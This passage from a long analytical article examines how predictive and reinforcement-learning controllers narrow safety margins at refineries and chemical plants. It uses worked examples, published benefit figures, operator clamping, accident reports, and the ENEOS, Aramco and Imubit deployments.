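The estimated reduction is mostly a rule of thumb. Muske and Finegan report that engineers typically assume 50 percent, but some apply this to the variance (σ²) and others to σ. In the running example, halving the variance reduces σ from 2 to 1.41 and puts the new average at 97.23, so the predicted shift is 1.15, compared with 1.96 when σ is halved.

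The choice of violation rate matters as much. If a plant has never crossed its limit, engineers cannot use its existing violation rate, so they choose an acceptable one for the new controller. Xu, Huang and Tamayo, in *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control Through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, consider it too conservative never to violate a limit and suggest 5 percent as a reasonable rate, which means deliberately allowing violations at a plant that had none.

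Another published method applies to plants that violate their limit too often. It replaces the real limit with one that the old operation violated only 5 percent of the time. If the limit is 100, the average 98 and σ = 2, readings exceed the limit 16 percent of the time, and the method substitutes a limit of 101.29. Once σ falls to 1, the method allows an average of 99.65, at which readings exceed the real limit 36 percent of the time. Muske and Finegan reject this method because they see no economic justification for a different limit.

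They also tested the calculations on a distillation column that concentrates ethanol, which had to be at least 74 percent pure by weight.

| | Manual purity control | Improved control |
|---|---|---|
| Average purity | 79.82% | 74.54% |
| Standard deviation | 2.495 | 0.263 |
| Time below the limit | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Time below the limit if readings were normal | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The distance from the average to the limit fell by about nine-tenths, from 5.82 points to 0.54, with almost no change in the violation rate. The last row, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, shows how far the readings were from a bell curve. Under manual control they formed two humps, and under improved control they had a longer tail on the side of the limit. The equal-violation formula still predicted the new average well, at 74.62 percent, but Muske and Finegan think this was a coincidence of the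 two distributions. Gordon goes further and writes that variations in controlled variables "are never normal". Departures from a bell curve matter because the formula depends on the tail of the distribution, where readings are fewest.

### Pricing violations and widening limits

Pierre Latour, who sells a competing method called Clifftent, argues that a fixed violation rate is the wrong starting point. In *Risky Business*, he sets the average by weighing the profit from approaching a limit against the cost of crossing it. In one example, the limit is 30 °C for an oil's pour point, the temperature below which it stops flowing. Perfect control at that limit would earn 100 cents a barrel.

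| Standard deviation | Average pour point | Expected profit (cents a barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 °C | 28.36 °C (best) | 86.00 |
| 0.625 °C | 28.36 °C | 92.95 |
| 0.625 °C | 28.81 °C (best) | 94.45 |

Steadier control produced 6.95 cents of the total 8.45-cent gain before anyone moved the average. This contrasts with the Matrikon view that the shift normally provides most of the value. The best margin shrank from 1.64 °C to 1.19 °C, whereas keeping the violation rate constant would have halved it to 0.82 °C. In this example, putting a price on violations preserves some of the margin that squeeze and shift would remove. But the method needs a believable price, and a refinery can estimate the cost of substandard oil far more easily than the cost of a rare explosion. Latour still concludes that maximum profit comes from tight control near the "cliff edge".

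Xu and colleagues also calculate how much a company would gain by widening limits. In the running example, raising the limit from 100 to 101.96 allows an average of 98.04 with σ still at 2, the same average that halving the variation allows. The two changes earn the same profit if profit depends only on the average. They differ physically because, with the raised limit, 2.5 percent of readings exceed 101.96 instead of 100.

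They applied their method to a unit that removes sulfur and nitrogen from gas oil, using about 26 hours of data. Moving the averages without reducing variation would have captured only 6.7 percent of the ideal benefit, so the existing predictive controller had already used nearly all the room that the 5 percent rule allowed. The program listed variables that could be steadied, or limits that could be widened instead, to capture 80 percent of the benefit. It did not calculate how the wider limits would affect the equipment.

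Some of the available margin is extra distance that operators keep after an incident, or because they don't fully understand the process. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* calls this a "neglected opportunity" that may be worth more than reduced variation. Operators may well be overreacting to a single incident, but incidents also reveal disturbances that rarely appear in ordinary data, so it would be a mistake to remove the margin without finding out what happened.

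### How researchers calculate back-off

Research methods differ mainly in what they assume about the variation. The Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality works for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. If α is the permitted violation rate, it gives

back-off = √((1 − α)/α) · σ

For α = 2.5 percent, the multiplier is 6.24 instead of 1.96. The average in the running example would then be 87.5 with σ = 2, or 93.8 with σ = 1, and either way a disturbance of +3 would leave it well below 100. Mowbray and colleagues note that such controllers run far from their limits and sacrifice performance, so the researchers multiply this back-off by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.31 would reduce the back-off to the bell-curve value.

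*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows for the assumed distribution itself being wrong. For a single variable, its back-off simplifies to

back-off = κ·σ + ρ/√α

where κ is the multiplier for ordinary variation and ρ measures how wrong the distribution might be. At α = 2.5 percent, each unit of ρ adds 6.3 units of distance. Halving the measured σ halves only the first term. To reduce the second, engineers would need evidence that the new controller also reduces the effect of errors in the assumed distribution.

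Other methods find the smallest sufficient back-off by trial, as the bioreactor controllers described earlier did. Examples appear in *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) and *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020). The method in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) keeps adjusting the back-off during operation, and some controllers reduce theirs as their models learn.

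A wider safety margin sometimes has little effect on normal operation. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) tests a controller that must keep a laser-heated surface below 800 K. Peak temperatures on three paths had reached 801 to 806 K. Lowering the controller's limit to 787 K reduced the peaks to between 792 and 800 K. Average laser power changed by less than 0.5 percent because the limit had affected only the peaks. The same margin would reduce profit more at a furnace whose profit depends on its average temperature.

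### Moving away from profit more slowly

The defense of smaller margins assumes that a controller moves away from a limit promptly. But a Shell patent, *System and Method for Superior Performance with Respect to Best Performance Values* (Amrit, Carrette and colleagues, 2021), describes a controller that deliberately moves more slowly when the move reduces profit. Amrit and colleagues observe that disturbances keep a plant moving most of the time. An ordinary predictive controller moves back toward its steady-state target from either side, so it loses extra profit that may be available on one side.

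Their controller instead measures its error from a "best performance value". This is the operator's setpoint or, for a variable with a price, the most profitable value within its limits, even if the plant cannot stay there.

Suppose the steady-state target is 98 and the best performance value is 100. An ordinary controller that squares the error from the target gives 97 and 99 the same penalty, 1. A controller that squares the error from 100 instead gives penalties of 9 at 97, 4 at 98 and 1 at 99, so moving from 97 to 98 reduces the penalty, while returning from 99 to 98 increases it. This controller therefore moves toward profit at its normal tuned speed and away from it more slowly. The program adjusts the best performance values by the smallest amount needed for the plant to settle at the steady-state target.

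The stated purpose is "pushing to the edges of the operating window". Where the profitable side is also the side nearest a limit, the variable will tend to spend more time there, and a bell curve may underestimate how often it crosses the limit. The controller still treats limits as constraints in its calculation, and the best performance value lies within them. The patent's legal claims are narrower than its summary, covering slower movement away from a setpoint that has become infeasible. The patent includes no plant trial that would show the effect on margins.

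### Published benefits and who reported them

After a project, engineers compare the plant's performance with data from before it. According to the Matrikon article, this comparison is fair only if the disturbances have stayed the same. Variation may fall because a neighboring unit became steadier, or rise because of changes elsewhere. A distillation column may vary more in summer, when cooling is scarce.

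Gordon gives formulas for the gains in production, feed and energy. In a worked example of a reactor, profit rises from $89.50 to $168.87 a minute, or about $40 million a year. Most of the increase comes from raising production from 100 to 185 gallons a minute, where the feed reaches its limit. Keeping the product's composition and temperature to specification at the old production rate is worth only $926,213 a year. The formulas have no term for the reduced time to respond. Gordon describes the optimizer as moving the process "to a point where control is more difficult but also more profitable".

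Most published figures come from companies with something to sell. The Matrikon article puts the benefits of predictive control at about 1.4 percent of operating costs. Eder writes that 5 percent improvements in yield, quality or utility consumption are common. Based on literature and interviews, a thesis, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives typical capacity gains of 3 to 5 percent and a payback period of two months to a year.

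Estimates of the benefit per barrel vary widely. Latour claims more than $1 from setting targets by the Clifftent method, while *The AI-First Refiner*, by the consulting firm BCG, estimates $0.10 to $0.50 from AI optimization of operations. The owner of Romania's Petromidia refinery reported more than $2.5 million in benefits and savings from advanced control in 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. At a throughput of more than 16,000 tonnes a day, that is roughly $0.06 a barrel. These figures measure different things, so they don't directly contradict one another, but a company could justify very different projects by choosing among them.

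Hawkins and Hackney, who worked for the chemical company LyondellBasell, recall in *Advanced Process Control* that projects often went ahead without a formal economic analysis because people generally accepted the benefits. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that predictive controllers and optimizers commonly lose half their original value within three years, and operators may clamp a controller's range or switch it off.

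## Refineries: what four decades of predictive control did to margins

Refineries have used predictive controllers since the 1970s, so they offer the longest record of what happens to margins when a computer holds a plant at its limits. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) date Shell Oil's first application to 1973. By 1980 Shell's engineers had finished four more on catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. In the same decade, the developers of a rival system justified it by the "squeeze and shift" described above.

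By the end of 1999, vendors had reported more than 4,600 applications of predictive control to Qin and Badgwell, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 percent of those the vendors classified. Lu (2014), an engineer at the vendor Honeywell, put the total across all industries at close to 10,000 in the lecture *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*.

Both totals are rough, because each vendor in the survey decided what to count as one application, from a controller with a single variable to an ethylene plant's controller with 603 outputs and 283 inputs. The survey also left out controllers that oil companies built or installed themselves. More recent figures cover single companies. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of the Extended Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports that Petrobras's in-house package runs on many units of Brazil's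 main refineries, and Control's *AspenTech recommits to innovation and service* describes an ExxonMobil system that optimizes production at 100 wells.

Engineers broadly agree that the first effect of these controllers is to run plants closer to their limits. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues write in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that people running a plant by hand typically keep a bigger safety margin and find it very hard to hold the plant at five or ten limits at once. A predictive controller can do this continuously. Richard McCormick, whose company installs such controllers, told Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, that they remove the operators' "safety cushion". These accounts describe normal practice and come from people who know it well, but they don't measure how much closer to its limits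 the average refinery moved.

### How operators clamp a controller

Many controllers did not keep plants at their limits, because operators narrowed the ranges in which the controllers could act. Boder, in *Switching off*, recalls a refinery whose staff had switched off a large optimizer on a catalytic cracker and left it off for quite a while. Over time, operators had narrowed most of the ranges for flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on the quantities the system controlled. Nearly all the basic controllers were at a limit, so the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

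Refinery controllers usually work in two stages. The first uses a linear program to find the best settings, assuming that all costs and effects are linear, and the second moves the plant toward those settings. The best settings lie at a corner where limits meet, so moving one limit can change several settings.

Suppose the controller can adjust the column's feed and the steam that boils the liquid at the bottom, both measured as percentages above or below today's flows. These are the effects:

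- One percent more of either flow raises the pressure drop across the column by one unit. The limit, which guards against flooding, is 12 units above today's value.
- One percent more feed adds one unit of impurity to the product, and one percent more steam removes one. Impurity is already at its limit.
- Each percent of feed earns 3, and each percent of steam costs 1.

The impurity limit requires steam to rise at least as much as feed. Raising both by one percent earns 2, so the controller keeps raising them until the pressure drop reaches its limit.

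| Situation | Feed | Steam | Pressure drop | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits as designed | +6 | +6 | +12, at its limit | At its limit |
| Operator caps steam at +2 | +2 | +2 | +4 | At its limit |
| Operator instead lowers the pressure-drop limit to −4 | −2 | −2 | −4, at the new limit | At its limit |
| Steam capped at +2, and dirtier feed adds 5 units of impurity | −3 | +2 | −1 | At its limit |
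| The same, with feed also held within 1 percent of today's flow | −1 | +2 | +1 | 2 units over |

Capping the steam keeps the pressure drop 8 units below its limit, whereas the controller would have run right at the limit without the cap. But nobody chose that margin to protect against flooding, and it disappears as soon as somebody removes the cap.

In the third row, the controller cuts the feed when it would otherwise have raised it. The operator may have had a good reason to lower the limit, such as a faulty gauge. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then staff may have forgotten to restore the old limit. The next shift then sees the controller keep cutting production for no obvious reason, and may well switch it off.

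The last two rows show how clamping limits the controller's response to a disturbance. With its original limits, the controller would have handled the dirtier feed by settling at +3.5 for feed and +8.5 for steam. With steam capped, it has to reduce the feed flow, and with both flows clamped, it cannot keep the product within the impurity limit. A clamped column can therefore run farther from flooding when conditions are steady but cope worse when its feed changes.

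The table also follows a rule that engineers use to diagnose these controllers: the number of manipulated variables free to move equals the number of controlled variables held at their limits. Each clamped flow means the controller can hold one fewer limit. This is easy to see with two flows, but the cracker controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has more than 100 variables, and an engineer investigating a problem may have over 400 trend lines to check.

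Boder gives several other reasons why operators intervene. The designers may have omitted a constraint that matters to the operators, the controller's model may no longer match the plant, or a shift may have missed the training. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. A few refineries prevent clamping by locking many of the limits, so operators can change only the essential ones or turn the controller off. Boder notes that locking the limits forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem but also stops good operators from using their judgment.

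### A controller can be on and do nothing

Companies commonly judge a controller by its service factor, the percentage of time it is switched on. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, aimed for at least 99 percent in 2012. The controller in the last row of the table would score 100 percent, even though it has no useful room to adjust either flow.

Allan Kern, a control engineer and prominent critic of this measure, argues in *The unfinished business of multivariable control* that most installed predictive controllers perform poorly and that the service factor is largely meaningless. He prefers to look at how much a controller uses its manipulated variables. If this were counted simply as the share of flows free to move, it would be 100 percent in the first row of the table, 50 percent in the second and zero in the last.

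Kern also suspects that companies leave abandoned controllers out of the average. Figures in Oil & Gas Journal (2006) make this plausible. The article cites an average uptime of 86 percent from a Shell survey and 77 percent from a study of ethylene plants. It also estimates that 25 percent of controllers fail within months and another 40 percent within about three years. If a company had abandoned 65 of its 100 controllers and ran the other 35 for 86 percent of the time, its true average would be about 30 percent. The uptime and failure figures are hard to reconcile unless the averages omit abandoned controllers. But the figures come from different samples, and companies sometimes revive failed controllers, so they don't prove that anyone left out the failures.

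Kern invented and sells a competing method that does not need detailed models, and an employee of Matrikon, the monitoring company, wrote the Oil & Gas Journal article. Both have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary predictive control decays, so it is useful to compare their claims with *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues. Its authors include employees of Honeywell, which sells predictive control, and Saudi Aramco, which uses it.

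Forbes and colleagues agree that deterioration is a growing concern. They cite a survey in Japan in which 33 percent of users named the response to deteriorating performance as a major problem. But they don't support Kern's claim about the majority of controllers, and they describe predictive control as a valued technology that many plants now expect to have. Since people with opposite interests report decay, there is good evidence that it is widespread, but only weak evidence for any particular percentage.

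The two sides disagree more sharply about the cause. In *What has industry learned about model-based multivariable control?*, Kern mainly blames models that go out of date as feedstocks, equipment and catalysts change. He has also written that the assumed life of a model fell first to five years and then to two. Forbes and colleagues reply, in effect, that most chemical processes do not change very quickly or often. They put more weight on the shortage of skilled engineers and on how well operators understand the controller. At Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities, plants made clearly better use of them where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with the engineers.

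An outsider can learn little about a plant's margins from the fact that it has a controller installed. A refinery can report a controller in service all year while its operators have in effect been running the unit by hand. A project that repairs a neglected controller and widens its limits again may, within days, use up margin that built up unintentionally over years.

### Taking over near the limit

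When something goes badly wrong, operators usually switch the controller off. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) spent more than a week observing operations at more than five refineries. *Plant + Control System + Human* describes advanced control there as all or nothing, with either the controller handling its part of the unit alone or the operators doing everything. Until it is switched off, the controller pushes the plant into the "corners" of its operating range. The operators therefore begin the recovery with little margin left and, often, without having made these adjustments themselves for some time.

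One incident shows why operators need to understand both the chemistry and the controller. In a catalytic cracker, hot catalyst heats the oil in a vertical pipe called the riser. A basic controller measures the riser's temperature and adds catalyst when the temperature falls. In this incident, a blower failed and the unit lost half its combustion air. The temperature dropped, but adding catalyst would have made matters worse. The correct response was to set the temperature target abnormally low so that the controller would not add any.

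McCormick says that once predictive control takes over, operators quickly lose their feel for how much to adjust a valve or a flow. Kern worries that some operators have forgotten, or never learned, how to run their unit without the controller. Forbes and colleagues also warn that operators may leave everything to the controller and blame it for any trouble.

Running closer to a limit and having an operator who is out of practice can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. In the earlier example of a slowly climbing reading, moving the average toward the limit cut the time available to respond from 11.8 minutes to 7.9 when harm began just past the limit. Suppose a practiced operator needs 6 minutes to find and correct the fault, and an operator out of practice needs 9. The practiced operator has enough time in both cases, but the other has enough only when the average is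 at its original distance from the limit.

This makes skill loss a serious possibility, but there is little research on it. Krebsbach and Musliner call their own evidence anecdotal, and they were helping to develop an assistant program for refinery operators. In *The MPC elucidator* (2002), Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues analyzed operators' work and found that displays made up of pages of numbers did not help operators monitor or diagnose the controllers effectively. That explains why operators might distrust a controller, but it does not show how fast their manual skill fades. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (2020), Ranjan and Kaisare still found few systematic attempts to measure operators' difficulties. They built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator for controlled experiments, and the simulation logs every keystroke.

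In 2012, McCormick considered practice on a realistic simulator the best remedy but thought that such simulators were too expensive for most companies. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* still noted a lack of formal guidance on using simulation to train operators. Clamping a controller may even preserve some skill, since operators then keep making the adjustments themselves.

### Alarms, trips and slow damage

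Refineries have always had other protections behind their predictive controllers. Commercial controllers usually enforce hard limits on what they adjust, such as a valve or a flow, but set "soft" limits, which can be exceeded at a penalty, on the resulting temperatures, pressures and product qualities. Qin and Badgwell explain that hard limits on these results can make a controller unstable or leave it with no solution after a large disturbance. When a controller cannot meet every limit, it prioritizes the ones engineers have ranked highest.

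Alarms, trips and relief valves must therefore stop a dangerous excursion. As with the reactor's pressure setpoint, a predictive controller can run the plant closer to the points at which these devices activate without changing their settings.

The 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, shows how these layers can fail to contain an upset. According to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*, water built up in a drum on a crude oil unit the day before the explosion, and liquid overflowed into other equipment. Relief valves opened on the feed to another unit. Powder & Bulk Solids' *BP Toledo Refinery Had Problems, Leak Before Fire* reports that vibration in the piping then caused a leak of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline.

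The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reports in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* that operators faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, about one every 12 seconds. Two employees eventually released naphtha from an overfilled vessel onto the ground. The vapor ignited and killed them both. An alarm that works well alone may be useless among thousands, so a refinery cannot assume that a smaller operating margin is safe just because it has many layers of protection.

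Alarms and trips do little to prevent slow damage. Refineries manage it with integrity operating windows, which the American Petroleum Institute describes in its recommended practice 584. Specialists set limits on temperature, pressure, acidity and other conditions that affect how fast equipment corrodes or weakens. Crossing a critical limit calls for an immediate response. Less urgent limits allow more time, and some mainly alert the specialists to a trend.

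A pipe that has 3 mm of metal to spare and loses 0.1 mm a year will last 30 years. If hotter operation doubles the rate, it will last 15, although the temperature may never set off an alarm. Engineers can enter the limit of the operating window into the predictive controller, but if higher temperatures are more profitable, the controller will tend to hold the pipe at that limit all year. A limit that is acceptable for occasional excursions may be too high for continuous operation, so the specialists need to know which to expect.

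### What accident reports can show

Investigations of other major refinery accidents point to similar problems. In 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, and an explosion followed five hours later. The official report, quoted in Yokogawa's *Ensuring effective decision support in a crisis*, blamed failures to manage the upset safely, including poor alarm management and displays. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* on the 2005 Texas City explosion found that an operator had overfilled and overheated a distillation column during startup, and that staff had skipped several steps in the procedure.

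*FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (CSB, 2022) lists process knowledge and safeguards for transient operation (periods such as startup and shutdown) among the safety issues. Safety News Alert reports that employees at the Wisconsin refinery did not adequately understand how to control the cracker's hazards during those periods.

The main findings in these cases concern alarms, procedures, training and safeguards. None of the cases clearly shows a predictive controller causing a refinery accident. This counts against the idea that such controllers often cause disasters directly, but it is weak evidence about smaller or indirect effects.

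One reason is that operators usually run startups and severe upsets with the controller off. The controller could still have contributed by leaving the plant near a limit beforehand, or by depriving operators of practice. To find out, investigators would need months of records showing the controller's targets, its clamped limits and when it was off. They might also describe the controller's effect without mentioning the controller. For example, they could list an operator's loss of manual skill under "process knowledge" or "training".

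Finding a predictive controller at an accident site would not show whether predictive control affects safety, either. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry*, a vendor's article, claims that companies have installed predictive control on almost all major types of refinery and petrochemical unit. If 80 percent of units have it and it has no effect on safety, about 80 percent of accidents will occur on units that have it. A useful comparison needs accident rates for similar units with and without working controllers. Even then, a company that maintains its controllers well may also maintain its pipes and trips better, which could by itself lower its accident rate.

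Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal a modest change in risk. Suppose 1,000 units each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and predictive control raises that risk by a fifth. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents rises from 10 to 12, but chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by about 3. Alarms, trips and relief-valve openings are much more frequent, so a refinery could learn more by comparing them on the same unit before and after it starts a controller, provided it also records which limits the operators have clamped.

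## Chemical plants: reinforcement learning in direct control

Predictive controllers usually send setpoints to basic controllers, which move the valves. In January 2022, a learned controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, began moving two valves directly. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese control-system maker that supplied the controller, reports 35 days of continuous operation. Almost everything known about this case and the later ones comes from suppliers and their customers, so the baselines they used for comparison matter.

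### Why operators set the valves by hand

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, so it needs steady heat and a steady level of liquid. Some of the heat is waste heat from the plant, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can cool the air suddenly and upset the balance.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff say they tried to automate the two valves with both the basic control system and advanced process control, without success. Operators therefore adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said in the same article that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked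 well. The trial therefore compares a learned controller with human operators and does not show how it would perform against a good predictive controller.

### Training, checks and protection

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It learned by trial and error on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. They then checked the trained controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. If the controller's behavior was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it again.

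For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted. JSR evaluated the controller's safety. The JSR manager in charge and the Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial had served together on a committee that wrote government guidelines for judging the reliability of AI in plant safety.

When the controller took over the valves, fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant kept its alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown devices. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The companies also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

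Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute called the design of the reward the key to the method. The companies name three aims: a steady level, a product within specification and as much use of waste heat as possible. They don't give the reward formula, its weights or the values of the limits. As the simulated house in Brussels showed, the weights can determine whether a controller stays within a limit.

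### What changed at the column

The column made no substandard product during the 35 days, and nobody took manual control. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 and had used it for more than four years by Sakura's 2026 talk.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened to the control model after a shutdown, which matters for judging its robustness. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. The later interview article describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway, but in that case the revised model produced most of the year's results.

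The best-known result is a 40 percent cut in steam use. The stated baseline is the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, not the plant's total energy use, and Yokogawa gives no absolute quantity. For example, if the column needs 100 units of heat and steam used to supply 30 of them, the cut saves 12 units of steam, and waste heat now has to supply 82 units instead of 70.

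It is harder to determine whether this moved the column nearer a limit. The controller holds the level within 5 percent of its target, and staff hope to reach 2 percent, but they give no figure for manual control. They also don't report moving the target toward a limit, the second half of "squeeze and shift". The steam saving, however, may have reduced a safety margin. Someone who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes needs a margin for changes between adjustments, and extra steam is one way to provide it. If operators used extra steam this way, part of the saving came from that margin. The margin isn't necessarily lost, because the controller can open the steam valve again. But if the waste heat failed in the example above, steam would have to replace 82 units of heat instead of 70.

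Operators could stop the controller at any time. During the 35 days, several telephoned a colleague first to ask whether that was all right, because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff told Yokogawa that they could always return to normal operation, which for these two valves had meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes. After four years, the operators will have had much less practice at this, though they also said they had picked up new know-how by watching the controller.

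Yokogawa has since put the method into its standard control system, CENTUM. A version that supports AI control went on sale on November 19, 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

### Gas treatment at Fadhili

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several FKDPP controllers were jointly running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These units wash natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

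In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. Yokogawa doesn't state the baseline, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Readers can't tell how much of the saving came from the controllers without knowing the amount and sourness of the gas the unit treated before and after.

This saving could well have reduced the safety margin. Suppose operators circulated 125 units of amine when the gas needed 100. Cutting the flow by 12 percent leaves 110. If the incoming gas becomes more sour and needs 115, the old flow would still have been enough, but the new controllers have to detect the change and increase the flow before the treated gas goes off specification. Yokogawa reports steadier operation, so the controllers may do this well, but it gives no figures for the sulfur left in the treated gas.

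After testing the controllers on a simulator, the company introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulator tests covered behavior at boundaries and that the interlocks stayed intact. The article also claims that FKDPP works "without predefined models", which is misleading because a simulator is a model. In its own definition, Yokogawa says only that the controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Yokogawa reports that operators now intervene much less, but doesn't describe how they would take over.

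### Neural-network controllers in refineries

Imubit's controllers, including the two at Big West Oil described earlier, usually send targets to a plant's existing control system. *PTQ Q4 2025 Issue* (Tan, 2025) describes one for a catalytic cracker that adjusts the heavy feed, the riser temperature and the air blower every two to five minutes. *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (Hwang and Mukund, 2022) and *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describe further cases. Tan, Hwang and Mukund all work for Imubit, which also lists the debutanizer's product limits on its website.

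| Unit | Objective | Limits | Nearer a limit? | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracker, 2022 | Profit at the refiner's prices | Regenerator temperature, valve pressure difference, carbon monoxide | Probably; staff had set cautious bounds before | $0.53 a barrel | Same feed rates without the controller, over two months |
| Big West debutanizer, 2025 | More gasoline and throughput | Flooding, 5% heavier material in the overhead product, gasoline vapor pressure | Already at its flood limit | 2% more throughput | Earlier operation, period not stated |
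| Cracker with additives, 2026 | Profit | Isobutene content, regenerator limits | Not reported | About $0.25 a barrel | Not stated |
| Furnace, 2026 | Conversion without excessive fouling | Tube temperature | Yes, operators pushed conversion further | About 33% less furnace downtime | Earlier operation, period not stated |
| Catalytic reactor, 2026 | Profit over the catalyst's life | Not listed | Runs harder early, gentler later | About 1.9% more yield | Not stated |

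The first row has the clearest baseline. On a cracker processing 100,000 barrels a day, $0.53 a barrel is $53,000 a day. Hwang and Mukund compared periods with and without the controller at the same feed rates, which removes feed rate as a source of error. But if operators tended to switch the controller off when the unit was in trouble, the periods without it would look worse for that reason alone.

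In the furnace case, the program forecast and recommended, and operators adjusted the firing themselves. The European refinery had suffered several unplanned furnace shutdowns a year, so a reduction of a third could mean one fewer shutdown a year. Still, the program helped staff run the furnace harder and interrupt it less by predicting how fast the tubes would foul.

For the catalytic reactor, designers included slow damage in the objective. Imubit extended the model's window from an hour or two to five days so that it could distinguish a brief rise in yield from the faster catalyst aging that followed. The controller then learned to moderate operation as the catalyst aged. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) contrasts this with conventional controllers that optimize only the next few hours.

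Imubit's controllers first advise staff, who later let them act directly. At the Big West refinery, operators can turn the controllers off. According to PTQ, the refinery also trains operators on offline copies of the controllers, with exercises such as a loss of cooling. This training may partly offset the loss of skill that a learned controller causes, but its value depends on how realistic the simulated emergencies are, and a refinery has few real ones to learn from.

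### Learned and linear models near a limit

An ordinary linear predictive controller uses a fixed gain for each pair of variables. The gain is the predicted change in one variable for a unit change in the other. A neural network can estimate a different gain for each state of the plant. Near a limit, this can change which operating points the controller calculates to be possible.

Suppose a cracker's air blower is already at its load limit. One unit of feed adds 2 to the load and earns 3. One degree of reactor temperature earns 2. In the linear model, it also adds 2 to the load, but in the plant's present state it adds only 1. One possible move is to cut the feed by one unit and raise the temperature by two degrees.

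| | Load added per degree | Change in load | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's prediction | 2 | −2 + 4 = 2 over the limit | Not allowed |
| Plant in its present state | 1 | −2 + 2 = 0, at the limit | −3 + 4 = +1 |
| Plant after a change of catalyst | 1.5 | −2 + 3 = 1 over the limit | Not allowed |

The linear controller rejects a move that is both feasible and profitable. Measurements don't necessarily correct this, because such controllers normally use them to shift predictions up or down without changing the gains. A network that has learned the right gain can make the move. PTQ (2022) shows a similar case at the cracker in the table of Imubit cases, where the controller cut feed to allow a higher reactor temperature, while the usual approach would have maximized feed. The article's chart puts the benefit at $40,000 a day.

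The risk appears in the last row, where a network trained only on the old catalyst would still predict a load exactly at the limit. The refinery in the Imubit case did change its catalyst, and the original training data did not cover the new one. Engineers retrained the model after several months, and its estimates of how temperature affected yields then fell into two distinct groups.

Linear models also make errors, often larger ones on average, but an engineer can work out in advance how large those errors can get. If the true gain is between 1 and 2 and the model uses 2, the predicted effect of a two-degree move is off by at most 2. With a network, the gain may depend on every input at once. Twenty inputs with three levels each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Many of those never occur in practice, but it is hard to know which of the rest matter.

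Imubit trains its controllers on millions of simulated situations with randomly chosen prices and limits, which teaches them to respond when an operator changes a limit. This training can't reveal errors in the simulator, because every situation runs on the same learned model.

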